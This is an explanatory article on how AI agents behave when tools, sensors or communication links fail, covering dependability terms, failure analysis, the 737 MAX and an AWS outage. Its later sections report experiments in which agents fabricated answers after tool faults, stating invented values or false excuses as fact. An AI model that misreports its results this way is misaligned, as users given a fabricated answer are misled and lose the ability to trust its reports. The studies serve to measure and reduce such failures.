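# AI agents that lose a critical tool, sensor or communication link

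## How an agent depends on its interfaces

An AI agent is a computer system in which a model, usually a large language model, works through a task over many steps by choosing actions and reading their results. On its own, a language model takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file, look down a corridor or move a pallet. Everything the agent learns about the world or does in it during a task passes through an interface, which is a point where the agent gets information from something outside itself or acts on it. Examples include a database query, a camera, a store where the agent keeps notes, and a radio link to a human operator. Robots and driverless vehicles also depend on interfaces, though their software mostly reads its sensors continuously instead of requesting each reading.

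An agent can lose an interface when a server crashes, a password expires, a lens gets dirty or a radio signal fades. Some of these losses only slow the agent down, because it can do the job another way. An interface is critical if its loss alone is enough to stop the agent from doing its task safely. Engineers have studied accidental breakdowns, as distinct from sabotage, for decades under the name of dependability, and most of the vocabulary for agents comes from that work.

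### The agent loop

A language model becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. That software, the harness, runs the model's tool calls, keeps time and feeds back the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt, which holds the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
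2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The harness runs the call, for instance by querying a database, and collects the output.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which decides on the next step.

The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The model doesn't run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the tool's schema (the required format of the request) and the returned result, but not the code that runs in between. The model can't directly observe the server, the cable or the clock. If a server restarts halfway through a query, that information reaches the model only if someone has written software to report it in text.

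The message an agent gets back from a tool call can contain very little information. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a result must include the identifier of the call it answers, but the content and the error flag are optional. When a weather service is down, a well-designed harness returns a sentence saying so and sets the flag, but the format also allows a result with neither.

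Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. In its release announcement of July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. A client inside the harness requests a list of tools from a server, then calls one by name, and the server returns a result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, the failure of an outside service or a badly formatted date comes back as an ordinary result marked as an error, which clients should show to the model. An unknown tool or a fault in the server itself instead produces a protocol error, which clients may show to the model but don't have to. The documentation of the TypeScript kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol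 error as a response the model never sees. A server can therefore report its own failure correctly without the report reaching the model.

A bad result causes harm in step 4, when the output enters the model's context. This is the text the model works from, which also holds the user's request and the model's own earlier words. Later steps build on the result. Unless another call happens to bring in a second source, the model has nothing to compare it with, so the agent acts as if it were true. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, call this silent ingestion. In their example, a read returns only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent adds them correctly but reports a total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure is 48,750. A missing result can also leave the agent working from a false value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that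 a model that has to infer a failure for itself may assert a value that no tool returned.

### A warehouse with six interfaces

A hypothetical warehouse, with invented numbers, illustrates the definitions. A language model runs twelve carts by telling each one where to go. The cart then drives itself there at 1.5 metres a second until it arrives or receives an order to stop. One pass through the agent loop takes five seconds, and six interfaces connect the model to the building.

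| Interface | What passes through it | Invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Camera service | A still image of any aisle, on request | New image every second |
| Position service | The aisle of each cart and its distance along that aisle | New values every second |
| Stock database | The number of pallets in each bay | Changes whenever a cart loads or unloads |
| Order tool | Orders to carts: go, load, unload, stop | Returns an order number within one second |
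| Memory store | The agent's own notes on open orders, blocked aisles and carts under repair | Holds one shift's notes |
| Radio link | Text messages to and from a human operator | Operator usually answers within two minutes |

A moving cart travels 7.5 metres during one five-second pass, so the agent acts on slightly outdated information even when everything is working.

### Losing sensing and losing state

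An agent's state is the information it holds about its task and surroundings, including what it has already done. Sensing supplies the new observations that keep this information correct. An agent can lose either one without losing the other, and each loss needs a different repair.

Suppose the agent loses sensing because the camera service and the position service both go down. It still has its notes, which record that cart 7 picked up two pallets from bay 14 and set off for the loading dock. The notes were right when written, but they become less reliable every second, because each moving cart may have travelled another 1.5 metres from its last recorded position. The agent cannot tell whether cart 7 has arrived or has met a fallen box on the way.

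If the memory store fails while the sensors all work, the camera still shows cart 7 at the dock with two pallets on it. The image does not show which customer's order those pallets belong to, or whether the agent has already sent another cart for the next two. If the agent sends a cart for them again, four pallets arrive instead of two. The agent has lost state, and better cameras would not help much, because an observation shows the current situation but rarely shows who has asked for what.

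Agents built on language models can also lose state while every server is running. According to Bolin, Codex resends the whole conversation with each request. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once), the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The model then no longer has any details that the shorter version leaves out.

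MCP now leaves more of this bookkeeping to the model. Since the July 2026 revision, the protocol has had no sessions, so a server cannot use the connection to determine which calls belong together. Model Context Protocol recommends that the server instead issue an explicit identifier, such as a shopping basket ID, and that the model repeat it in each later call. This makes the identifier visible in the model's context, but if it drops out of the context, the agent can no longer find the basket, even though the basket and its contents are still on the server.

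### Faults, failures and how long they last

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separately defines "failure", "error" and "fault", which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. Its definitions have become standard. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. An error in this sense can sit in a system for months without producing an error message.

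These links form a chain because one component's failure is an external fault for the next. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to agents this way, treating a failing tool server as an external fault from the client's side. In the warehouse, a bug in the stock database (a fault) deletes a row (an error), and the database reports that bay 14 is empty (a failure). That report is a fault for the agent. It puts a false belief into the agent's state (an error), and the agent sends a cart to the wrong bay (a failure). An investigator will find a bad decision by the model if they start from the cart, or a bug if they start from the database. The chain can also stop early. The missing row does no harm if nobody asks about bay 14 before the next stock count.

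Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. The fewer provisions a system has for another system's failure, the more it trusts that system, and they note that this trust may be unthinking. By this measure, an agent with no plan for a failed position service trusts that service completely, even if its designers never discussed it.

An interface can fail in three ways. It can return an explicit error, such as a message from the stock database that another program has locked the table. It can return wrong content, meaning a well-formed answer that is false, incomplete or out of date. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gives the example of a cache that returns a stale value of the correct type. Or it can give no response, which stalls the loop at step 3 because the model produces nothing until the harness sends it another prompt. The harness may wait forever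 unless it has a time limit, which can turn the missing response into an explicit error.

Wrong content and no response both count here as silent failures, since neither comes with an error message. Other papers classify failures differently, so readers who compare their results have to translate between their terms. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" only when no service arrives at all, and call any failure without a warning "unsignaled". Iannillo and colleagues group explicit errors with wrong answers as content failures, and delays with missing replies as timing failures.

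Whether a retry makes sense depends largely on the fault's persistence, or how long it lasts. A permanent fault, such as an expired password on the order tool, recurs on every call until someone corrects its cause. A transient fault, such as a briefly locked database table, clears up without help, so a retry succeeds. An intermittent fault comes and goes. If the radio link drops whenever a crane passes in front of the antenna, one message getting through is little evidence that the next one will. Permanent faults dominate the public bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, though people are also more likely to report faults that last. The agent cannot tell these cases apart at the first failed call, because a bad reply looks the same whether the fault will last a second or a week.

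### A position service that stops updating

The warehouse's position service consists of a program that computes where the carts are and a small cache that answers requests with the latest computed value. At 10:00:00 the program crashes, but the cache keeps running and answers requests with the last positions computed before the crash.

At that moment cart 7 is passing the 12-metre mark in aisle 4, on its way to a crossing at 27 metres. Cart 9 is waiting at the edge of the crossing and needs four seconds to get over it. At 10:00:05 the model requests positions and gets the reply that cart 7 is at 12 metres, when it is actually at 19.5. If the reply were correct, cart 7 would need ten seconds to cover the remaining 15 metres, and the crossing would stay free until 10:00:15. The order to cart 9 goes out at 10:00:10, apparently with a second to spare, but cart 7 reaches the crossing at the same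 time.

Nothing in the loop malfunctioned. The reply came promptly and in the right format, the harness detected no error to pass on, and the model's arithmetic was sound. Avižienis and colleagues would class the breakdown as a halt, in which a service's output becomes constant. Viewed one call at a time, the failure is wrong content, and it is permanent because it lasts until someone restarts the program. It is also hard to spot from the values alone, because a healthy service returns a constant position for any parked cart. The crashed service's answers remain correct for parked carts, but for moving carts they are off by 1.5 metres for every second since the crash.

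If the two carts miss each other, the false value leads to further errors. At 10:00:15 the model requests the position again and still gets 12 metres. Two identical readings ten seconds apart are consistent with a broken-down cart, so the agent notes in the memory store that cart 7 has broken down, radios the operator about a stalled cart in aisle 4, and orders cart 3 to collect the load. Each step is reasonable given the text in the context. At 10:20 an engineer restarts the position program, and correct values return within a second. The note in the memory store still lists cart 7 as broken down, and the agent will read it the next time it plans a route.

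## Finding the interfaces an agent cannot do without

Preparing an agent for the loss of an interface starts with an inventory, because a builder cannot plan for the failure of a dependency they have not noticed. The builder lists everything the agent depends on, works out how each item could fail and what the agent would then treat as true, and estimates how often each failure will happen. The results show which interfaces are critical.

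### Listing the interfaces

The warehouse's designers could name its six interfaces from memory. Others come to light when someone follows a single request from start to finish and writes down every outside system it passes through. Suppose the agent wants to know how many pallets are in bay 14:

1. The harness sends the prompt to the model provider, the company that runs the language model, and waits for a tool call to come back.
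2. The harness looks up the stock database's network address. Programs usually know a server by its name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates that name into an address.
3. A login service confirms that the agent may read the database.
4. The warehouse's own network carries the query and the reply.
5. The harness checks its clock to decide whether the reply is overdue.

This adds five interfaces to the list. The human operator is a sixth, because the operator may be away even when the radio link works. One operator can also answer only so many questions at once, a limit that also applies to people who remotely assist driverless vehicles.

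The model provider needs separate treatment because an agent that loses its model can't decide how to respond, as it still could after losing a camera. The carts would keep driving to their last destinations unless ordinary software in the harness or the carts ordered them to stop.

Unlike the original six, name lookup, the login service and the network support several other interfaces. If the order tool, the stock database and the memory store all use the same login service, the agent loses all three when that service fails. The inventory should therefore record which entries rely on each shared service.

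### Working through the failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace engineers formalised in the 1960s, is a method for going through such a list. The analyst starts from one part, asks how it could fail, and traces the consequences up to the whole system. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, defines a failure mode as the way something fails, and a failure effect as the consequence for an item's operation, function or status. Of the several versions the handbook describes, the interface version is closest to an agent's needs. It covers expected exchanges of data or power that stop or get worse, as well as erroneous ones.

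An agent acts on its state, so its table needs a column for what the agent would take to be true after the failure. Three rows for the warehouse might look like this:

| Interface and failure mode | What the agent would take to be true | Effect on the warehouse | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position service returns old positions (wrong content) | Each cart is where the reply places it, so moving carts seem to have stopped | Two carts may collide at a crossing | Nobody would at present; a time of measurement on each position would show its age |
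| Order tool rejects every order because its password has expired (explicit error) | The latest order did not go through, which is correct | No stop order reaches a cart, and moving carts carry on to their destinations | The error message, but only when the agent next sends an order |
| Radio link loses the operator's messages (no response) | The operator has not answered yet | The agent waits for advice that will never come, or misses a warning about a person in an aisle | A silence much longer than the usual two minutes; a regular test message would settle it sooner |

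The order tool's failure is the easiest of these to recognise, but it may be the most dangerous. The password could expire during a quiet spell, and the agent would find out only when it sent its next order, which might be an order to stop. Sending a harmless order every few minutes, such as telling a parked cart to stop, would reveal the problem earlier. The last column of the position service's row shows a gap in the design, because the warehouse has no way to detect that failure.

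The builder decides whether an interface is critical by asking what the agent could still do safely without it. The order tool is clearly critical. The position service is too, because the agent would track twelve moving carts poorly from still images requested once every five seconds. Whether the radio link is critical depends on the task. The agent can move pallets without it unless the warehouse's rules require the operator's approval before a cart enters an aisle where someone is working.

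Twelve interfaces that can each fail in three ways give 36 rows, so the builder needs a way to rank them. Lindsey rates each failure mode from 1 to 5 on severity, on likelihood, and on the provisions for detecting or preventing it. A failure mode with a likelihood of 0.1% or less counts as not credible. For an agent, this cut-off is better applied to a whole shift than to a single call, because a failure with a 0.1% chance per call has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a thousand calls.

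The handbook recommends starting the analysis early in the design and updating it after tests and after every change in design or operation. For an agent, these changes include a new version of a tool server or a switch to a different model.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when engineers rate a failure's severity too low. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the Boeing 737 MAX, covers the loss of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157. The review traces both crashes to wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The false reading activated MCAS, flight control software that pushes the nose down when that angle is high.

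The aircraft had two of these sensors. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, MCAS ran on one of two flight control computers, which alternated between flights, and it used only the sensor on that computer's side. That sensor was therefore a single point of failure, an item whose failure alone makes the system fail because nothing else compensates for it. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one because of a calibration error during an earlier repair.

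Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The certification rules required an FMEA only for the more serious ratings of "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so Boeing did not have to do one. KNKT concluded that an FMEA could have identified the single point of failure.

The rating was based on simulator tests and on assumptions about pilots. The tests reproduced the tail surface movement that MCAS would command, but not the false sensor reading behind it. They also covered only 0.6 degrees of movement, although Boeing later raised the system's limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within three seconds and correct the movement fully. In the real failure, the same sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays wrong, so the crew had to deal with several alarms at once. On the aircraft's previous flight,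 a different crew had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Tracing the failure from the sensor upwards would have listed these effects together in one row.

The severity rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. A "major" failure could have a probability of up to one in 100,000, but a "hazardous" one had to stay below one in ten million. KNKT estimated one sensor failure per million hours on the 737 MAX, which is acceptable for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. That estimate is rough because it comes from a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing's records for all 737 models list 25 stall warning activations, mostly from faults in these sensors, over more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per ten million hours, roughly the limit for a hazardous failure.

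The pilots also had no warning that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had designed one for their displays, but the installed software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, and Lion Air had not. The missing warning had already made it harder for the maintenance engineers to find the fault after the previous flight. Listing an alert in the last column of an FMEA table is of little use until someone has checked that the alert works on the system as installed.

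Boeing's corrected software compares both sensors, and MCAS no longer uses their readings when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right. Pilots can fly without MCAS, so switching it off is an acceptable response. An agent that needs the disputed value to continue its task would have to find a third source or stop.

### How often each kind of failure occurs

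The likelihood ratings should be based on data. For MCP tool servers, Iannillo and colleagues used public bug reports. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 open-source repositories and took up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each, which left 57,240 discussion threads after filtering. A language model classified every thread by the kind of failure and its persistence, and two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads to check the method. Agreement was high, particularly on the kind of failure.

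About three quarters of the threads did not describe a failure. The researchers could assign both a failure type and a persistence to 13,824 of the rest, and these became the set of faults that they could inject into a running agent. Sorted into the categories used here, their counts are:

| Kind of failure | Reports | Share of reports | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,841 | 71.2% | 92.2% |
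| Wrong content | 2,640 | 19.1% | 91.7% |
| No response | 1,134 | 8.2% | 84.9% |
| Late response | 209 | 1.5% | 75.1% |
| All | 13,824 | 100% | 91.3% |

Timing failures, which make up 9.7% of the failures in the paper, include both missing and late responses. Missing responses and wrong content together account for 27.3%, so more than a quarter of the reported failures were silent.

The share of permanent faults is a much less reliable guide to daily operation, because people mostly report faults that last and that they can reproduce. Suppose a group of tools has ten permanent faults and a thousand brief ones in a year, and users report every permanent fault but only one in a thousand of the brief ones. Then 91% of the faults in the issue tracker (ten of eleven) are permanent, even though 99% of the faults that occurred were brief.

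Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile, not a measure of how often tools fail. Injecting this mix into running agents sharply lowered the agents' scores. To support the general pattern, they cite an older study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, in which 61.4% were consistently reproducible, a majority but well below 91%. The tracker probably also undercounts silent failures, because users can't report wrong answers they never noticed.

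The counts are therefore most useful for deciding which rows belong in the table. They support including wrong content and missing responses for every tool server. A builder would get better estimates of the rates from their own system's logs. The MCP reports are not useful for cameras or radio links.

### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time during which an interface works. At 99.9%, an interface is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If an agent needs all six of its interfaces at once and their outages are independent, the availabilities multiply:

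0.999⁶ ≈ 0.994

The agent can work 99.4% of the time and is out of action for about 52 hours a year. Counting the six hidden interfaces at the same availability lowers that to 98.8% and raises the downtime to about 105 hours. These figures assume that the interfaces fail independently, which is pessimistic here. If all twelve always failed at the same moments, the agent would lose only 8.8 hours a year.

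The same multiplication applies to a series of tool calls. If each call succeeds 99.5% of the time, the chance that fifty calls all succeed is 0.995⁵⁰, or 77.8%, so more than one task in five has at least one failed call. For all fifty calls to succeed in 99% of tasks, each call would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, or fail about once in 5,000 calls.

This result again assumes that failures are scattered at random. A tool could also average 99.5% by working perfectly except during long outages that take up 0.5% of the time. Nearly 99.5% of tasks would then run without a failed call, and the few that fell within an outage would get nothing from the tool. The average success rate doesn't distinguish these two cases, which need different remedies. If failures are scattered, allowing one retry per call, where repeating the call is safe, raises the chance of completing all fifty calls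 from 77.8% to 99.9%. During a long outage, the agent needs another way to do the job.

A second interface of the same kind can serve as a backup. Suppose the warehouse adds a mobile phone link to its radio link, and each is available 99% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, so at least one works 99.99% of the time. That leaves less than an hour of downtime a year.

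Real links often share something, such as a power supply. Lindsey defines a common cause failure as several failures with the same origin, and gives vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the examples. If a tenth of each link's failures strike both links at once, the calculation has two parts:

- Shared failures take out both links for 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time.
- The remaining failures, 0.9% for each link, coincide by chance for 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time.

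The total is about 0.108%, so the pair is available about 99.89% of the time. Downtime rises from under an hour a year to about nine and a half hours, nearly all of it from the shared cause. A third link with the same weakness would reduce that by less than an hour. Halving the share of common failures, for example by giving one link its own battery, would cut the downtime to about five hours, so it is worth checking what the existing links have in common before buying another one.

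### An empty address record at Amazon

The inventory should show shared causes of failure, but these can lie several layers below the tools an agent calls. An October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had such a cause. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to an empty DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs that looked up DynamoDB's address for the Northern Virginia region got no address back.

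AWS updates these records automatically. One program writes plans that list the machines each address should lead to, and three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply them. The copies run independently at separate sites so the work continues if one fails. On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the main regional address, another copy had applied a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every machine's address from the record.

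The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no copy could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS had installed the extra copies to make the system more resilient, but the failure arose from an interaction between two of them, which a calculation that treats copies as independent leaves out.

The connection failures lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, just under three hours, which is about a third of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year. As a result, customers had trouble launching new servers for about 14 hours, although servers already running stayed healthy. AWS's service for running short programs on demand, its call-centre service and the service that issues temporary login credentials all had errors during the night and again the next morning. An agent's harness could have kept running on an existing server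 while its database, its login service and some of its tools, which an inventory might list as three separate interfaces, failed together.

Moving to another region would have helped only partly. Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could still read and write those copies, but some users of Amazon's data warehouse service could not run queries in any region because a defect made the software look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Large disruptions also recur in that region. AWS's post-event summaries include one there in 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

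During the outage, AWS's customer support site switched to another region as designed, but it also relied on a component that supplied account information. AWS had built the site to bypass this component if it returned an explicit error, but not if it returned wrong content. The component returned invalid responses, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users. For almost three hours, customers could not open or read support cases about the outage.

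## What agents do when a tool fails

Agents built on language models usually react when a tool reports a failure, but they often accept a false result if it arrives in the expected format. This weakness is similar to that of Amazon's support site. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments published in 2026, in which researchers deliberately broke tools and recorded how the agents responded. Each experiment measured something different, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

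| Experiment | Runs | Models | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 1,920 | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and a standard version | Whether the agent treated the result as a problem, and whether it still completed the task |
| Kaynar and colleagues | 2,100 with a fault | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whether the final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure |
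| Iannillo and colleagues | 1,350 | gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | Quality of the work, scored out of 10 |

The numbers before "B" give a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

### Noticing the fault

Kraishan took 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The benchmark's file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings are simulated by ordinary programs. Software between the agent and the tools injected at most one fault per run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced error messages. The fourth kind of fault, silent corruption, let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

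A language model then read the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told which runs contained a fault.

| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Detection rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of each other, even though the agent has to retry after a timeout, make a new plan when a tool is missing and rewrite its request when a parameter has been renamed. An agent only has to read the error message to detect these errors, but to spot a corrupted value it has to compare the value with what it expected. Kraishan's examples of corrupted values include a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a list that has become shorter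 since the agent last saw it.

The agents also reported problems with more than a quarter of the correct results, so some of the 58.8% were probably complaints they would have made anyway. A rough correction assumes that false alarms are equally common among corrupted results and independent of real detections. In that case, 73.2% of the corrupted results would not have drawn a complaint by chance, and the agents caught 44% of those:

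(58.8 − 26.8) / 73.2 ≈ 0.44

The same correction for explicit errors gives 88%. These figures are imprecise because the experiment had only 24 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% is 46% to 71%, and the judge agreed with a human reader on 86% of the runs that both labelled. These uncertainties are much too small to explain the gap between explicit errors and wrong values.

Two other experiments support the pattern. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disrupted different stages of tool use in 15,456 test cases with seven models, and disrupting the tool output did the most damage. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested the effect of the error label more directly. Its main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to ask a single tool for a value and always got an unusable result. Under the main prompt, the model never answered dishonestly when the result carried an error status.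 When the status was "ok", the share of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% when the result broke off before the value to 45.3% when a redaction mark replaced the value. Dishonest answers included invented or unusable values stated as fact and false excuses for not giving the value, such as a nonexistent policy.

### Recovering from a single fault

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. This test is strict because language models choose their words partly at random and may complete the same task in different ways. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the recovery rate should be compared with 63.3% rather than 100%.

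| Fault | Recovered | Extra steps compared with a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.47 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, which Kraishan attributes to retries being unable to restore a lost capability. The other faults mainly added steps. After a fault, the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault. These calls usually had different arguments, and fewer than 2% of runs contained three identical calls in a row.

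The recovery rate for wrong values is less reassuring because it measures only what the agent changed and leaves out what it told the user. If the warehouse agent reads a false pallet count and reports it to the operator, the run still counts as a recovery because every pallet is in the right place, even though the operator has the wrong number.

It is also unclear how much noticing a fault helps. Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs when they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% when they did not, but this comparison is misleading because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from. Among runs with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, though the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. Some models may be better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

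### Answers that no tool supports

Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents told the user at the end of a task. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks with known answers. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault and gave every task an alternative route to the answer. Brief faults, such as a timeout, cleared on half of all retries, while lasting ones returned on every attempt. A language model compared each final answer with the correct one.

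| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

An agent's success rate does not reliably predict how it fails. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers about equally often, but when they didn't, Haiku fabricated an answer about half the time and DeepSeek about a sixth of the time. Users who are told that the agent failed can look for the data elsewhere, but those who receive a fabricated answer have no reason to.

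The results also varied by fault:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Command ends with an error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
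| File or record not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Agents fabricated by far the most when a tool returned partial data. The 38.3% rate is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model, but the evidence for this is modest. The kind of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so neither predicts the outcome of a single run well. Much of the difference between faults also comes from one of them, partial data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6% to 16%, a narrower range than across models.

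The success rate for denied permissions was low partly because the experiment barred agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that rule, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but the smaller Llama model's rate reached only 4.2%. Many operators would want to keep such a rule, because a file's permissions may be restricted for a good reason.

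### Half of a sales table

The sales table from which an agent reported 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750 shows why partial data is so hard to catch. Suppose the table has eight rows, with invented values that add up to the paper's totals:

- The first four rows contain 12,000, 9,000, 6,500 and 4,500 dollars, a total of 32,000.
- The last four contain 5,750, 4,500, 3,500 and 3,000 dollars, a total of 16,750.

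The agent asks for the whole table, but the tool returns only the first four rows, without an error message. The agent mistakenly reports their sum as the total for all rows, although nothing in the result showed that the table had only four rows.

To notice the mistake, the agent needs information from outside the result, such as a separate count showing that the table has eight rows. Checking the sum would not reveal the mistake, because each number is genuine and the addition is right. A monitoring program that compares the answer with the tool's output would also find that they match. Repeating the call would not help, because this fault was persistent and would cut the data short again. Even if the agent knew it had half of the rows, it could not work out the total from them. Doubling the sum gives 64,000 dollars, which is 15,250 too high.

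If the tool had returned "permission denied" instead, the agent would have had no numbers to add. Kaynar and colleagues tested this difference by keeping the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changing only what the tool returned. They ran each of 27 tasks three times with each of the four models, or 324 runs for each kind of result.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
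|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 22.8% | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| A denial | 60.5% | 23.5% | 16.0% |

Honest failures were about equally common in all three conditions. Compared with a denial, partial data lowered the share of correct answers by 18.5 points and raised fabrication by 19.2 points. This is likely because a denial prompted the agents to look for the alternative route, while partial data gave them no reason to.

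Partial data increased fabrication much more in some models than in others. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. The smaller Llama model fabricated almost as often with a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%).

The 3.5% rate for cut-off results in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* does not necessarily contradict these findings, because the result in that experiment broke off before the one value the user had asked for, which made the gap visible. A gap is harder to notice when the partial result still yields an answer, as when an agent totals half a sales table.

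### Fabrication and repeated retries

Kaynar and colleagues found that when a fault was lasting, agents that retried more often fabricated fewer answers. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. The latter group ended 82.2% of its runs in honest failure. One might expect more fabrication after repeated failures, because the agent is running out of steps and its context is full of error messages.

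This comparison mixes different faults, so it does not show that retrying makes agents more honest. A call that returns partial data does not visibly fail, so runs with this fault fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. Agents retried more often when permissions were denied or logins were missing, and for those faults the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however many times they retried.

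The runs with partial or malformed data are better evidence of when the mistake happens. The fault fired in 609 of them, and in 554 of those (91%) the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Of these 554 runs, 27.8% ended in fabrication. Most of the agents therefore accepted the bad data when they first saw it, before a long series of retries could have affected them. Only 55 runs had more repeats, too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

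### Faults that do not go away

Iannillo and colleagues exposed agents to the mix of faults they had found in public bug reports, where 91% of the faults were permanent. They used 25 tasks, each with its own MCP server, and ran the two gpt-oss models in three agent frameworks. These were LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which are both widely available, and a planning loop from MCP-Bench, the test suite whose method they used to generate the tasks. A language model scored the completed runs, and unfinished runs scored zero.

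The faults lowered the average task completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a fall of 60%. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. An operator who only checked whether runs had finished would have missed most of the drop in scores.

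This fall is much larger than the loss of recovery in Kraishan's experiment, but the two studies used different measures and different faults. Kraishan's agents faced a single fault that a retry could overcome in most cases, while the faults here were permanent. The larger fall with permanent faults fits Kraishan's finding that a missing tool did the most harm.

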